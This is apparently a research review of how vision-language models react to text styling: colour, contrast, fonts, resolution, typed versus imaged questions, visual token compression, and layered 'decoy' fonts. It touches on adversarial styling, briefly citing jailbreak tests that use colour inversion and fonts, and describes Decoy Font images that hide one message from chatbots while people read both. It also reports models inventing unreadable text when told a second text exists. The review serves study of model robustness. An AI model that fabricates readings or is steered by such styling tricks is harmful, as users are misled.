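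IDEFICS2 is the exception, because colour still changed many of its labels. Its range grew from 0.52 on the short texts to 0.78 on the long ones, while LLaVA-Vicuna's grew only from 0.12 to 0.16. A range of 0.78 means that the labels in its two most extreme conditions differed by a total of 78 steps across the 100 texts, so at least 39 texts received different labels in those conditions. This seems hard to reconcile with the model following the first half 93% of the time. Both can be true if the 93% describes all-black text, or if most of the labels that didn't follow the first half occurred in a few colour conditions.

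The two sets differ in both length and arrangement, so the comparison cannot show which difference made position so important. Testing short texts that put all the praise first and all the criticism last would help separate the two effects. Many real documents are arranged this way, including reviews that list advantages and then drawbacks.

### A highlighted wrong answer

To test contrast, Ide and colleagues used 100 questions from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Each image showed a question and up to 600 characters of the passage around its answer. They printed the text in one of six greys, from 1 (almost black) to 240 (almost white) on a scale of 0 to 255. In one condition, they left a single wrong word in full black. They used CLIP to choose this decoy, picking the word in the passage closest in meaning to the correct answer.

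The induced error rate is the share of answers that contain the decoy. The table also gives each model's F1 score without any highlighting, averaged over the six greys. F1 measures how well the words of an answer match those of the correct one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced. A perfect match scores 1.

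| Model | F1 | Induced errors, level 1 | Level 128 | Level 192 | Level 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS2-8B | 0.054 | 24% | 27% | 32% | 36% |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | 0.056 | 19% | 20% | 22% | 25% |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 0.053 | 27% | 24% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.745 | 4% | 4% | 5% | 6% |

Fading the surrounding text can account for only 12 points of IDEFICS2's 36% rate. At level 1, that text was almost as black as the decoy, so the decoy was barely highlighted, but it still appeared in 24% of the answers. If the two conditions are treated as independent samples of 100 questions, the 95% interval for the 12-point increase runs from about −1 to 25 points. A paired comparison of the same questions might narrow the interval. LLaVA-Mistral's rate was the same at the final level as at level 1.

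A more serious problem is that three of the four models had F1 scores of around 0.05 even before anyone highlighted a wrong word, so they were barely doing the task. Some of their induced errors may simply come from long answers. A reply that copied a 100-word passage containing a two-word answer would have a precision of 0.02, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.04. It would also contain the decoy, so it would count as an induced error.

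Qwen2-VL was the only model that could answer the questions reliably, and highlighting the decoy hardly affected it. Its average F1 was 0.745 without highlighting and 0.738 with the decoy in black. Highlighting the correct answer in black raised F1 to 0.828.

Ide and colleagues interpret the rising error rates as a shift towards whatever stands out. Poor legibility could produce the same result, because when the rest of a passage is too faint to read, the one legible word is a reasonable guess. Ide and colleagues also asked each model to read single words at different contrasts, and found that accuracy rose steeply over a narrow range of contrasts that depended on the model and the font size. A useful control would be to fade the whole passage, including the decoy, and count how often the decoy still appears in the answers.

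Highlighting can also convey meaning. *Biasing LLM response with visual stimuli* (2024) reports that VLMs' answers to multiple-choice questions shifted clearly towards an option that had been marked beforehand. A ticked box suggests that somebody has already chosen an answer, so a model may defer to it for reasons that have little to do with contrast.

### The CLIP hue probe

To look for a cause inside the models, Ide and colleagues tested how colour changes CLIP's representation of a word. They drew six words ("warm", "cold", "safe", "dangerous", "good" and "bad") in colours from all around the colour wheel and passed each picture through CLIP's image encoder. CLIP represents images and text as vectors in the same space, so subtracting its text vector for "bad" from its text vector for "good" gives a direction from bad to good. Projecting a picture's vector onto that direction measures how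 far towards "good" the picture lies.

Several words moved together along this line as their colour changed, closer to "good" around green (120° on the colour wheel) and closer to "bad" around blue (about 250°). The words themselves did not change, so CLIP's image vectors evidently mix some information about colour with information about meaning.

The probe's result for green fits Qwen2-VL, whose labels became more positive when positive words were green. Its result for blue would predict a weaker or even negative effect, but blue positive words also gave Qwen2-VL its largest positive shifts. If the effect originates in CLIP, the LLaVA-v1.6 models should show it most clearly, because they use CLIP as their vision encoder, yet they responded least to colour. Ide and colleagues describe the probe as consistent with the sentiment shifts and do not claim that it reveals the mechanism in every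 model.

Colour also appears to be a fairly weak signal in CLIP when an image contains readable words. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used the Stroop task, a psychology test in which the word "red" might be printed in blue. On 90 such conflicts, CLIP matched the picture to the correct word 97.8% of the time but to the correct ink colour only about 20% of the time. When they scrambled the letters into a nonsense word, about 78% of its answers matched the ink, so CLIP can register ink colour, but a readable colour word usually overrides it.

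Teker and colleagues then edited CLIP's image vectors. Moving a vector along a direction associated with a word reliably changed CLIP's answer, while moving it along a colour direction had much less effect. Shifting sentiment may take less colour information than naming the ink's colour, particularly when a text is balanced between praise and criticism. Even so, a visible wave in the probe's graph does not show that colour has a strong enough effect to change a complete model's answer.

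*Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) found that when a word appeared on a coloured background, CLIP named the written word 59% of the time, the background colour 38% of the time and the font colour 2% of the time. It also found that CLIP does not associate black, white and grey with the idea of colour. Ide and colleagues report every sentiment score against a baseline of black text on white, so changing the text from black to green may change more than its hue.

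### Hue and brightness

Ide and colleagues set their colours by the stored values of the red, green and blue channels. They used three intensities, in which each channel that a colour uses is set to 34, 85 or 136 out of 255. A strong green is 136 in the green channel and zero in the others, and a strong blue is 136 in the blue channel and zero in the others. They acknowledge that these colours differ greatly in brightness even though their values are equal.

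The standard measure of brightness on screens is relative luminance, which runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition* defines it as a weighted sum of the three channels, in which green counts most:

luminance = 0.7152 × green + 0.2126 × red + 0.0722 × blue

The formula uses channel values proportional to light, so a stored value of 136 becomes about 0.246. The strong green then has a luminance of 0.7152 × 0.246 ≈ 0.176, compared with 0.052 for the strong red and 0.018 for the strong blue, so green words are about ten times as bright as blue ones. Stronger colours are also brighter, because raising a channel from 34 to 136 multiplies its light by about 15. Larger shifts at higher intensities could therefore come from vividness, brightness or both.

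Neither brightness alone nor reduced legibility explains the sentiment results. Green and blue differ greatly in luminance, yet they produced the largest positive shifts in Qwen2-VL. Green text contrasts less with a white page than black text does, but if this had made the positive words harder to read, the labels should have become more negative.

This confound may affect the hue probe more. If saturation and the maximum channel value stay fixed around the colour wheel, blue is the darkest hue, close to the dip at 250°. The brightest hue would be yellow, at 60°, rather than green, so brightness would account for only part of the curve. Repeating both experiments with colours of equal luminance would show how much of each effect is due to hue.

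### How well VLMs perceive colour

A model that cannot detect the colour of a word will also appear robust to changes in that colour. Newer models can usually name text colours when the question offers a short list of options. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 VLMs on printed text with four options per question, and 13 named the colour correctly at least 89% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 97.6%, GPT-5.2 99.6% and Gemini 3 Flash 100%.

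The two exceptions, Pixtral-12B and GLM-4.5V, scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. They did equally badly on questions about font and size, which suggests a more general problem with the test format. None of the 15 models scored above 34% at telling regular, bold, italic and bold-italic text apart. Models are thus more likely to detect emphasis when a word is coloured than when it is bold.

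Colour is harder to recognise in ordinary pictures. *ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 VLMs with people on 1,448 items. One task asked what colour an object was, or whether a colour was present. People scored 92.0% and Gemini 2 Flash 80.3%, while the two small LLaVA-v1.6 models scored 29.0% (Vicuna) and 21.1% (Mistral). These are the two models that hardly responded to coloured words, so part of their apparent robustness may be due to poor colour perception.

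They still respond to text colour to some extent. Teker and colleagues also gave the Stroop task to complete VLMs, asking, "What color is the word in this image?" LLaVA-Vicuna named only the ink colour in 54.4% of conflicts. Qwen2-VL named the ink colour in 60.0% of conflicts when simply asked for it, but in only 31.1% when a longer prompt also told it to ignore the word. Across nine further wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. A single fixed prompt, as in the sentiment test, may therefore give a poor estimate of how sensitive a model is to colour.

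*Vision Language Models Inherit Human Color Perception* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B on small colour differences in more than 68,000 trials. The models had to match colours, spot the odd one out or say whether two colours were the same. ΔE00, a formula that colour scientists designed to match human vision, best predicted which differences the two models could detect. It did better than distances calculated from the pixel values, even though a model receives exact pixel values and could in principle detect any difference.

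The match with human vision was less complete when lightness varied along with hue. In further tests of Qwen3-VL, the first-stage patch vectors followed pixel values much more closely than ΔE00, so the human-like pattern must develop later in the network. This suggests that, in the sentiment experiment, equal steps in channel values may not be equal steps for a model either. Sensitivity can also differ between hues. *VLM's Eye Examination* (2024) found that the early models LLaVA and InstructBLIP distinguished reds best and greens worst.

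Yue, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth*, asked eight VLMs from the past year which of two pairs of colour patches differed more. GPT-5.4 was right 92% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 88%, and four Qwen3-VL models between 75% and 79%. Guessing would give 50%. With only 24 trials per model, these differences are uncertain. In a separate naming task, each model gave the expected basic colour name for only two or three of eight patches under neutral light. The expected names came from a formula, so some mismatches may be borderline colours that people would also name differently.

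Vision encoders tested without a language model seem to match human vision less well. In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) held luminance constant and compared 50 encoders with the regions of colour that people cannot tell apart from a reference colour. For each reference, they took 250 samples from inside the human region and 250 from outside, then picked the 250 that the encoder treated as most similar to the reference. The overlap between these and the human samples was at most about 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match, and it was lowest for blues. A random pick would give an overlap of about 0.33, because it would share 125 samples with the human region out of 375 in the two sets combined. Even the highest score is therefore worse than chance, which makes the results hard to interpret and may point to a problem with the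 measure.

### Normalising the style of text

Ide and colleagues suggest three safeguards:

- **Normalisation.** Software redraws all writing in a standard style before the model sees it.
- **Cross-checking.** A system extracts the text with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of writing into ordinary text, and compares the model's answer to that text with its answer to the image.
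- **Style-invariance checks.** Developers test whether a model's answers stay the same when only the styling changes.

They did not test any of them. The closest thing to a test of normalisation is in *ColorBench*, where Liang, Li and colleagues converted the images to greyscale and asked the same questions. Accuracy fell on most tasks, as expected for questions about colour. But most models improved on optical illusions and on finding camouflaged animals and objects, where colour is misleading. Removing colour can therefore prevent some mistakes, but it also removes information that other questions need, such as the red that may mark a loss in a financial table.

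Converting the image to greyscale would also leave some of the styling in place. A conversion that preserves luminance turns the strong green described above into a medium grey (about level 116) and the strong blue into a much darker one (about level 36), so the green words would still stand out from black text. Redrawing all the text in black on white would remove this difference and undo the colour inversion used in some of the jailbreak tests described below. But it might lower accuracy in other cases, since van Sprang and colleagues found that most models did slightly better on questions in coloured type.

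They also partly tested the OCR approach by telling models to transcribe a question from an image before answering it, and comparing the accuracy with that of answering directly. Among questions the models could read correctly, the change ranged from a gain of 10.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL-32B on systems of equations to a loss of 13.1 points for DeepSeek-VL2-Small on general-knowledge questions. The test is partial because the image remains in the model's input and can still influence the answer. A stricter version would send only the extracted text to a second model, which would remove the effect of styling but also lose any meaning the colours carried.

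*ColorBench* tests whether recolouring photographs affects models' answers. It includes 493 pictures with questions that do not depend on colour, and nine recoloured versions of each picture. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered correctly on all ten versions for 46.2% of the pictures, and for 69.9% when it reasoned step by step first. The best model, InternVL2.5-78B, scored 86.2%. Pictures that a model got wrong in their original colours also count as failures, so these scores combine general accuracy with robustness to recolouring. For written text, comparing each answer with the same model's answer to a black-on-white version would measure the effect of styling more directly.

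## The same question as text and as an image

Moving a question from typed text into an image can change a model's answer, just as colouring a few words can shift the sentiment it finds in a text. Van Sprang and colleagues gave 15 VLMs from 2024 and 2025 the same questions in three forms. The text form is typed, the image form is a picture of the same words, and the mixed form combines the two, for example by showing a multiple-choice question as a picture and typing its options.

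The questions came from MMLU (exam questions on 57 subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM-Symbolic (mathematical word problems). Van Sprang and colleagues added 150 new puzzles, each a small system of equations with a single whole-number answer. They left out questions of more than 800 characters and rendered the rest as black text on white at high resolution. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the commercial models ran with extended reasoning off or at its minimum. The main analysis counts only questions that a model had transcribed perfectly.

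### Two measures of consistency

The render-equivalence rate (RER) measures how often the form of a question makes no difference to the answer:

RER = (questions with the same answer in all three forms) / (all questions)

The cross-modality failure rate (CFR) measures how often a model that can solve a question fails when the form changes:

CFR = (questions answered correctly in only one or two forms) / (questions answered correctly in at least one form)

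Suppose that a model answers five multiple-choice questions like this:

| Question | Correct answer | Text | Image | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | C | B | B | B |
| 3 | D | D | A | D |
| 4 | B | C | B | C |
| 5 | A | B | C | D |

The model's answers to questions 1 and 2 stay the same across all three forms, so the RER is 2/5 = 40%, even though its answer to question 2 is wrong. It answers questions 1, 3 and 4 correctly in at least one form but only question 1 correctly in all three, so the CFR is 2/3 ≈ 67%. Question 5 lowers the RER but does not count toward the CFR, because the model never answers it correctly. Accuracy is 40% in each form, so comparing averages would not reveal these inconsistencies.

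### Consistency in 15 models

RER ranged from 6.6% to 90.7%. The table shows seven of the models, with their accuracy on MMLU in the text and image forms.

| Model | RER | CFR | MMLU, text | MMLU, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 8.7% | 89.3% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% | 8.9% | 90.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7% | 13.6% | 83.3% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 26.0% | 84.4% | 77.0% |
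| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3% | 40.3% | 81.6% | 78.4% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9% | 82.3% | 47.0% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6% | 98.0% | 29.5% | 25.3% |

Misreading explains little of this spread. Adding back the questions that a model had transcribed wrongly lowered its RER by at most 1.6 points.

The lowest consistency scores reflect weak ability as much as inconsistency. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny was close to guessing on MMLU, and a model that guesses at random among four options gives the same answer all three times in only 1/16 of cases, about 6%. On open-ended questions, weak ability lowers consistency even more, because wrong answers rarely match. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was 87.6% consistent on ARC but 13.3% on the equation puzzles, where it solved fewer than half in any form.

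Larger models did not do much better. InternVL3 scored 78.4% with 14 billion parameters and 80.8% with 78 billion, while Qwen2.5-VL scored 83.7% with 72 billion, slightly lower than with 32 billion. Each question had only one typed version, so the test does not measure how often a model changes its answer between two typed wordings. Some of the inconsistency may be ordinary sensitivity to the prompt.

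### The advantage of typed text

Twelve of the 15 models did better on MMLU when the question was text. They may have seen these published questions as text during training, which could explain part of the advantage. The equation puzzles were new, so the models could not have memorised them, and only nine of the 15 did better with text. Several of the differences on the puzzles were just one or two out of 150. Van Sprang and colleagues conclude that models are inherently better with text, but the puzzle results support this only weakly.

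The gap persists in some newer models. *VISTA-Bench* presents 1,500 questions both as text and as images, and most of them also come with a separate picture. GPT-5.2's score fell from 69.5% to 57.8% when the question became an image, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from 81.9% to 80.3%. A small open-weight model, MiMo-VL-7B-RL, lost 0.3 points, so a model doesn't have to be large to have a small gap.

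These gaps depend heavily on the set-up. On the text-only questions in *VISTA-Bench*, which draws on MMLU, GPT-5.2 lost 13.0 points. Sun and colleagues tested the same model on all of MMLU and found a loss of 1.4 points. The two tests differ in rendering, prompts and choice of questions, any of which could explain the different results.

Sun and colleagues attribute much of the gap to shorter reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, Qwen3-VL-8B's answers averaged 617 characters when the problem was text and 32 when it was an image. Its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 30.7%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 95.1% of the problems as text, 94.9% when the image contained both the problem and the instructions, and 4.5% when the problem was in the image but the instructions were typed. The model could evidently read the problems in the images, so illegibility cannot explain the drop.

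On questions about whole research papers, accuracy was higher with images than with text. GPT-5.2 answered 77.3% correctly from pictures of the original pages and 51.9% from the extracted text. Plain synthetic images of the same papers gave 70.9%, 19 points above text, so the look of a real page can explain only a small part of the gain. Sun and colleagues suggest that real pages help because they resemble the documents in the models' training data.

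### Transcribing first

If reading were the main difficulty, telling a model to transcribe the image before answering should help. Van Sprang and colleagues tried this and got mixed results. GPT-5-mini gained between 0.7 and 1.2 points on each of the four question sets, while InternVL3-2B rose from 53.1% to 64.6% on the word problems but fell from 33.3% to 9.3% on the equation puzzles.

Sun and colleagues also separated transcribing the problem from solving it. In one condition, the model did both in a single reply. In another, it only transcribed the problem, and a new request then gave it the transcription as typed text to solve. The figures are accuracy on GSM8K.

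| Model | Typed problem | Image, direct answer | Image, single reply | Image, two requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 56.9% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 77.9% | 68.2% |

Using two requests recovered all the performance the smaller models had lost, so their transcriptions must have contained what they needed to solve the problems. GPT-5.2 had lost no performance, and the extra step only gave it another chance to make a mistake.

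*VISTA-Bench* used separate OCR software for the transcription, so the answering model never saw the question as an image. With the recent PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 52.3% to 56.0%, compared with 59.1% for the original text. With Tesseract, an older OCR program, the score fell to 33.2%. The remaining 3.1-point gap with PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 more likely comes from transcription errors or lost formatting, because the model received typed text whether it was given the transcription or the original. *VISTA-Bench* instead treats the gap as evidence that pictured and typed language are not equivalent for a model.

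### Resolution

For their rendering tests, van Sprang and colleagues made ten images of each of 1,085 MMLU questions, using resolutions of 50, 100 and 200 dots per inch (DPI). Doubling the DPI doubles the width and height of the image in pixels, including the height of the letters.

Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of perfect transcriptions was still 92.2% at 100 DPI, so nearly all of its fall came between 100 and 50 DPI. Each arrow below runs from 200 to 50 DPI.

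| Model | Perfect transcriptions | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, perfectly transcribed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.3% → 57.4% | 83.8% → 73.4% | 83.6% → 82.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.1% → 89.6% | 87.5% → 83.1% | 87.5% → 84.0% |
| Mistral-Small | 96.6% → 73.9% | 81.4% → 74.6% | 81.5% → 78.3% |
| InternVL3-14B | 88.6% → 88.9% | 83.5% → 80.2% | 84.2% → 80.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92.9% → 73.9% | 70.9% → 71.6% | 71.4% → 76.1% |

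Haiku lost 10.4 points overall but only 1.5 on images it could transcribe, so poor legibility explains most of its decline. InternVL3-14B lost about 3 points even though it transcribed equally well at both resolutions and used about the same number of visual tokens.

The last column needs caution because the images that a model can still read at 50 DPI may contain easier questions, which could be why Gemma seems to improve. A model can also answer correctly without a perfect transcription. At 50 DPI, the figures imply that Haiku answered about 62% of the questions correctly when its transcription contained an error, compared with 25% from guessing.

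RER was lower on these images than in the main test, partly because more versions had to agree. GPT-5-mini's RER on MMLU was 85.8% with three versions and 67.6% with eleven (one typed version and ten images). If each version independently had a 95% chance of producing the model's usual answer, the expected RER would be about 86% with three versions (0.95³) and 57% with eleven (0.95¹¹). So the decline is not evidence that the extra renderings were especially disruptive.

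In preliminary tests for *VISTA-Bench*, two open-weight models were least accurate with 9-point type and generally most accurate with 32- to 48-point type. At 64 points, accuracy levelled off or fell slightly as the text wrapped onto more lines.

### Fonts

van Sprang and colleagues compared DejaVu Sans, Courier New and a cursive font. On correctly transcribed images, 12 of the 15 models had a difference of no more than 2 points between their best and worst fonts. The exceptions were Phi-3.5 (5.3 points), DeepSeek-VL2-Small (4.3) and InternVL3-2B (3.3). Without the transcription filter, Haiku scored 76.3% with Courier New and more than 82% with the other two, so that font mainly made the text harder for it to read.

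Sun and colleagues found much larger effects, with font changing accuracy by up to 38 points. They compared a standard font with a monospaced font, a handwriting font and inverted colours, across 20 combinations of model and question set. The handwriting font lowered accuracy the most, and its effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 20 combinations. Van Sprang and colleagues also reported accuracy for each font, so the studies can't disagree because one measured consistency instead of accuracy, as Sun and colleagues suggest. The cause may be the choice of handwriting font, the models or the prompts.

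Handwriting may lower accuracy for reasons other than illegibility. When Sun and colleagues had two models transcribe handwritten text, the models got only 0.9% to 6.1% of words wrong, and these errors did not predict which questions they would answer incorrectly. With 50 questions per combination, though, the test could easily have missed a moderate link. *VISTA-Bench* found a smaller drop in accuracy with a brush-script font, in which Qwen3-VL-8B scored 64.5% on MMLU, compared with 68.5% in Arial. Ordinary fonts made little difference. The jailbreak tests below address whether fonts also affect refusals.

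### Red and yellow text

Most models in the study by van Sprang and colleagues scored higher with red text than with black at the same resolution, and several also improved with yellow. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 81.9% with black text, 86.8% with red and 85.5% with yellow.

Each question appeared in one of six colours, assigned in rotation, so each colour had only 180 or 181 questions. Treating the two groups of questions as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 10.3 points for Qwen's 4.9-point gain with red. By the same calculation, no gain from red or yellow in any of the 15 models exceeds its margin of error.

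Thirteen of the 15 models did better with red, but all of them were tested on the same sixth of the questions in red. If those questions happened to be slightly easier, most models would improve together whatever the colour. The black baseline covers all the questions and appears to average over three fonts, while the coloured text used only one.

van Sprang and colleagues also point out that every model did better with at least one colour than with black. If colour had no effect and each of the six comparisons were equally likely to go either way, a model would still beat its black score at least once with a probability of 1 − (1/2)⁶ ≈ 98%. Showing the same questions in black and in red, in one font, would test the effect directly.

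### Similarity inside the model

To look for a cause of inconsistency, van Sprang and colleagues compared how open-weight models represent the same concept in different forms. They used 1,000 photographs, their labels as typed words, and pictures of those words. For each item, they averaged the token vectors into one vector and compared pairs by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors i and t point in the same direction:

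similarity = (i · t) / (|i| × |t|)

They then checked whether each photograph's vector was closer to its own label's vector than to any of the other 999. A model's alignment score is the share of correct matches at its best layer, and guessing would give 0.1%. Models with higher scores tended to have a higher RER. Pictures of words matched typed words better than photographs did.

That last result is consistent with other tests. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in questions with images and found that performance dropped much less when the images showed the written words than when they were natural pictures of the things the words name. In a chess test by van Sprang and colleagues, GPT-5-mini answered yes-or-no questions correctly 96.4% of the time from a typed description of the position, 94.0% from a diagram and 61.5% from a photograph of the board.

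The link between alignment and consistency is a correlation across about a dozen models, some from the same family. A more capable model could have both well-aligned representations and consistent answers without one causing the other. Van Sprang and colleagues therefore leave the causal question open. They propose training a model to make its representations more similar and checking whether its RER rises.

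Internal features that predict disagreement between a model's answers to two input formats may not cause it. In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, Cho and Park (2026) tested three models that accept both audio and images. They found directions in the models' internal vectors that predicted whether the audio and image answers would disagree, but shifting the vectors along those directions changed the answers no more than a random shift did. Shifting them along directions that encode the chosen answer had a large effect. Applying this shift to only one input created disagreement in 77% to 100% of items, compared with 5% to 25% when it was applied to both.

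A property that predicts disagreement therefore does not necessarily cause it. But moving a vector towards another answer will naturally change the answer, so the experiment does not explain why disagreements arise in normal use. Its results for audio and images also may not apply to text.

Training experiments by Sun and colleagues come closer to identifying a cause. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer problems shown as images with the solutions it had written when the same problems were given as text. Its accuracy on GSM8K problems shown as images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%. The vision encoder was left unchanged, so its output must already have contained enough information to solve most of the problems. This shows that, at least for this model and task, the language model's response to images can cause a large gap between text and image accuracy. The experiments do not test whether making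 the representations of text and images more similar would have the same effect as this training.

### Text compressed into images

Some developers turn text into images because an image can represent a long passage with fewer tokens. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) presents a model built for this. Its encoder divides a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel page into 4,096 patches and compresses them into 256 visual tokens, so each token covers a square of 64 by 64 pixels. The model transcribed text with about 97% precision when there were fewer than 10 text tokens per visual token, and about 60% when there were 20.

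Its mistakes can be large. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) follows one example in the 256-token mode. At 2,500 text tokens, a ratio of about 10, the transcription was almost perfect. At 3,000 tokens, the model invented half of the first sentence, and by 4,000 tokens the output was unrelated to the original. A user who saw only the fluent output would have no sign that it was wrong.

Accurate transcription does not guarantee good answers either. DeepSeek-OCR transcribed the equation puzzles perfectly with its own prompt but scored 0% on every reasoning task that van Sprang and colleagues gave it, because it did not follow the instructions. Among the general models whose tokens they could count, only Qwen2.5-VL-32B did better with images than with text while using fewer tokens. At 50 DPI, it used about 105 visual tokens instead of 142 text tokens, a ratio of only 1.4.

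Font size determines much of the trade-off between token count and score. *Visual Text Compression as Measure Transport* (2026) compared 10, 12 and 14 points while keeping the font, colours and layout rules fixed. Going from 12 to 10 points saved tokens but lowered the average score. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) reduces this loss by enlarging only the parts of the page that the model attends to most. With base text just 3 or 5 pixels high, enlarging the top 2% of patches improved Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on two question sets.

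Layout also matters when the font size stays the same. *RAGOCR* (2026) widened the page from 400 to 800 and then 1,600 pixels, and accuracy rose from 59.9% to 61.5% and then 62.7%. The paper attributes the gain to longer lines suiting the way encoders process patches, but fewer line breaks or the page's different shape could also explain it. For code, the visual features that matter depend on the task. In *Can Vision-Language Models Handle Long-Context Code?* (2026), changing the font hardly affected results on a benchmark that relies on a program's overall structure, but changing the layout did, probably because it disturbed the indentation. Small type hurt performance more on tasks that depend on exact characters.

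## Overlaid text and image resizing

Shrinking an image usually makes its text harder for a VLM to read. When two texts overlap, shrinking can also change which one the model reads. If the model receives a smaller copy of the image a user sees, the user and the model may read different words.

### Fine outlines and broad shading

Spatial frequency is a measure of how often brightness rises and falls across an image. Thin outlines change from light to dark within a few pixels, so they have high spatial frequencies. Soft, broad shading changes gradually and has low ones. Researchers often count in cycles per image, where a cycle is one light band plus one dark band. Each cycle needs at least two pixels, which sets a limit on the detail an image can hold:

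maximum cycles across the image = width in pixels / 2

An image 512 pixels wide can hold up to 256 light-dark cycles across its width, and one 64 pixels wide can hold only 32. Software that shrinks an image typically blends neighbouring pixels, so thin outlines tend to fade into their surroundings while broad shading survives.

In *Hybrid images*, Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006) combined the fine detail of one picture with the broad shading of another. One of their examples looks like a tiger up close and a cheetah from a few metres away. Stepping back has much the same effect as shrinking the picture, because the fine detail becomes too small for the eye to resolve.

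Viewing time also affects which picture people see in a hybrid. Oliva and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people who saw a hybrid for 30 milliseconds identified the coarse picture, while people who saw it for 150 milliseconds identified the detailed one first. Neither group noticed that there were two pictures, so people can also miss a layer, at least when they have no time to look again.

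### Two texts in one image

Eric Lu, founder of the font company Mixfont, applied a similar idea to type. His Decoy Font places the thin outline of one letter over the blurred, dark shape of another. According to Dezeen's *Decoy Font by Mixfont* (2026), people can read both texts by squinting, shifting focus or moving, and usually see the dark letters more vividly. Lu designed the font so that chatbots would read the outlined letters and miss the message in the dark ones.

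İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* with DecoyBench, a set of 300 images in this font. One image has "SORRY ROBOT" in outline over "HAPPY HUMAN" in shading. The two texts in each image have the same number of words and characters, averaging about 17 characters. Six commercial VLMs and two people from a group of ten read each image at 512 by 512 pixels and at 64 by 64 pixels. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the whole text, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces.

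The models received either a plain prompt, which asked for all the text in the image, or a guided prompt, which explained that the image had two layers and told the model to read the outlines first and then the shading. The table gives the results with the guided prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 dates from 2025 and the other models from 2026.

| Reader | Outlines, 512 px | Shading, 512 px | Shading, 64 px | Texts returned per 512 px image |
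|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7% | 96.3% | 98.7% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 1.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.0% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 1.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 99.3% | 0.3% | 95.0% | 1.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.7% | 1.0% | 97.3% | 1.80 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% | 1.87 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 94.0% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 1.99 |

People read both texts in 96.0% of the large images. The six models together read the shading correctly in 6 of 1,800 attempts with the guided prompt and in none with the plain prompt. At 64 pixels, neither people nor models could read any of the outlines, but the models read between 93.7% and 100% of the shaded texts across the two prompts.

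### Why the smaller image is easier

The results at 64 pixels show that the models can recognise the shaded letters from very little visual input. Under OpenAI's published patch rule for GPT-5.6, a 512-pixel image takes 256 patches and a 64-pixel image takes four. GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra therefore read phrases of about 17 characters from four patches, although they missed the same phrases when given 256.

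Resizing by the provider cannot explain why the GPT and Claude models failed on the large images, since 512 pixels is within the limits of both. İncidelen and colleagues suggest that models may prioritize fine outlines over shading when an image contains both. That fits the results, but shrinking the image both removes the outlines and makes the shaded letters smaller and more compact. A model might struggle with large, soft letters even if nothing were drawn over them. Showing the shading alone at 512 pixels would separate the two explanations, but the study did not test the layers in isolation.

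People could also take as long as they liked and view the screen from any distance, which in effect gave them several versions of each image, whereas a model receives one version per request. Combining each model's reading of the outlines at 512 pixels with its reading of the shading at 64 pixels would give both texts for at least 92.7% to 97.0% of the images, depending on the model. These figures assume the worst case, in which errors at the two sizes never fall on the same image. A system that sent both sizes might therefore match human readers on this test, although nobody has tried it.

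### What the guided prompt changed

The guided prompt told the models to attend to the shading as if the image were blurred. A person can follow that instruction by squinting, but a VLM without image-editing tools can only use the vectors it already has.

The prompt did lead some models to return more texts. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from an average of 1.09 texts per large image to 1.99, and Gemini 3.6 Flash from 1.02 to 1.87. Almost none of the added texts were correct. İncidelen and colleagues found that the models sometimes picked out a few real letters and filled in the rest, but usually produced a phrase unrelated to the shading. They did this even though they were instructed not to guess and were free to return just one text. The two Claude models almost always returned one text, so they missed the shading but rarely made up a phrase.

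The same thing happened on the small images. Although the outlines were no longer legible, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash still returned about 1.4 texts per image with the guided prompt. Telling a model that a second text exists can therefore make it report one it cannot read.

Partial matches are weak evidence that the models read some of the shading. The study also scored answers by Levenshtein similarity, which is based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. In its usual form, the score is:

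similarity = 1 − (edits / length of the longer text)

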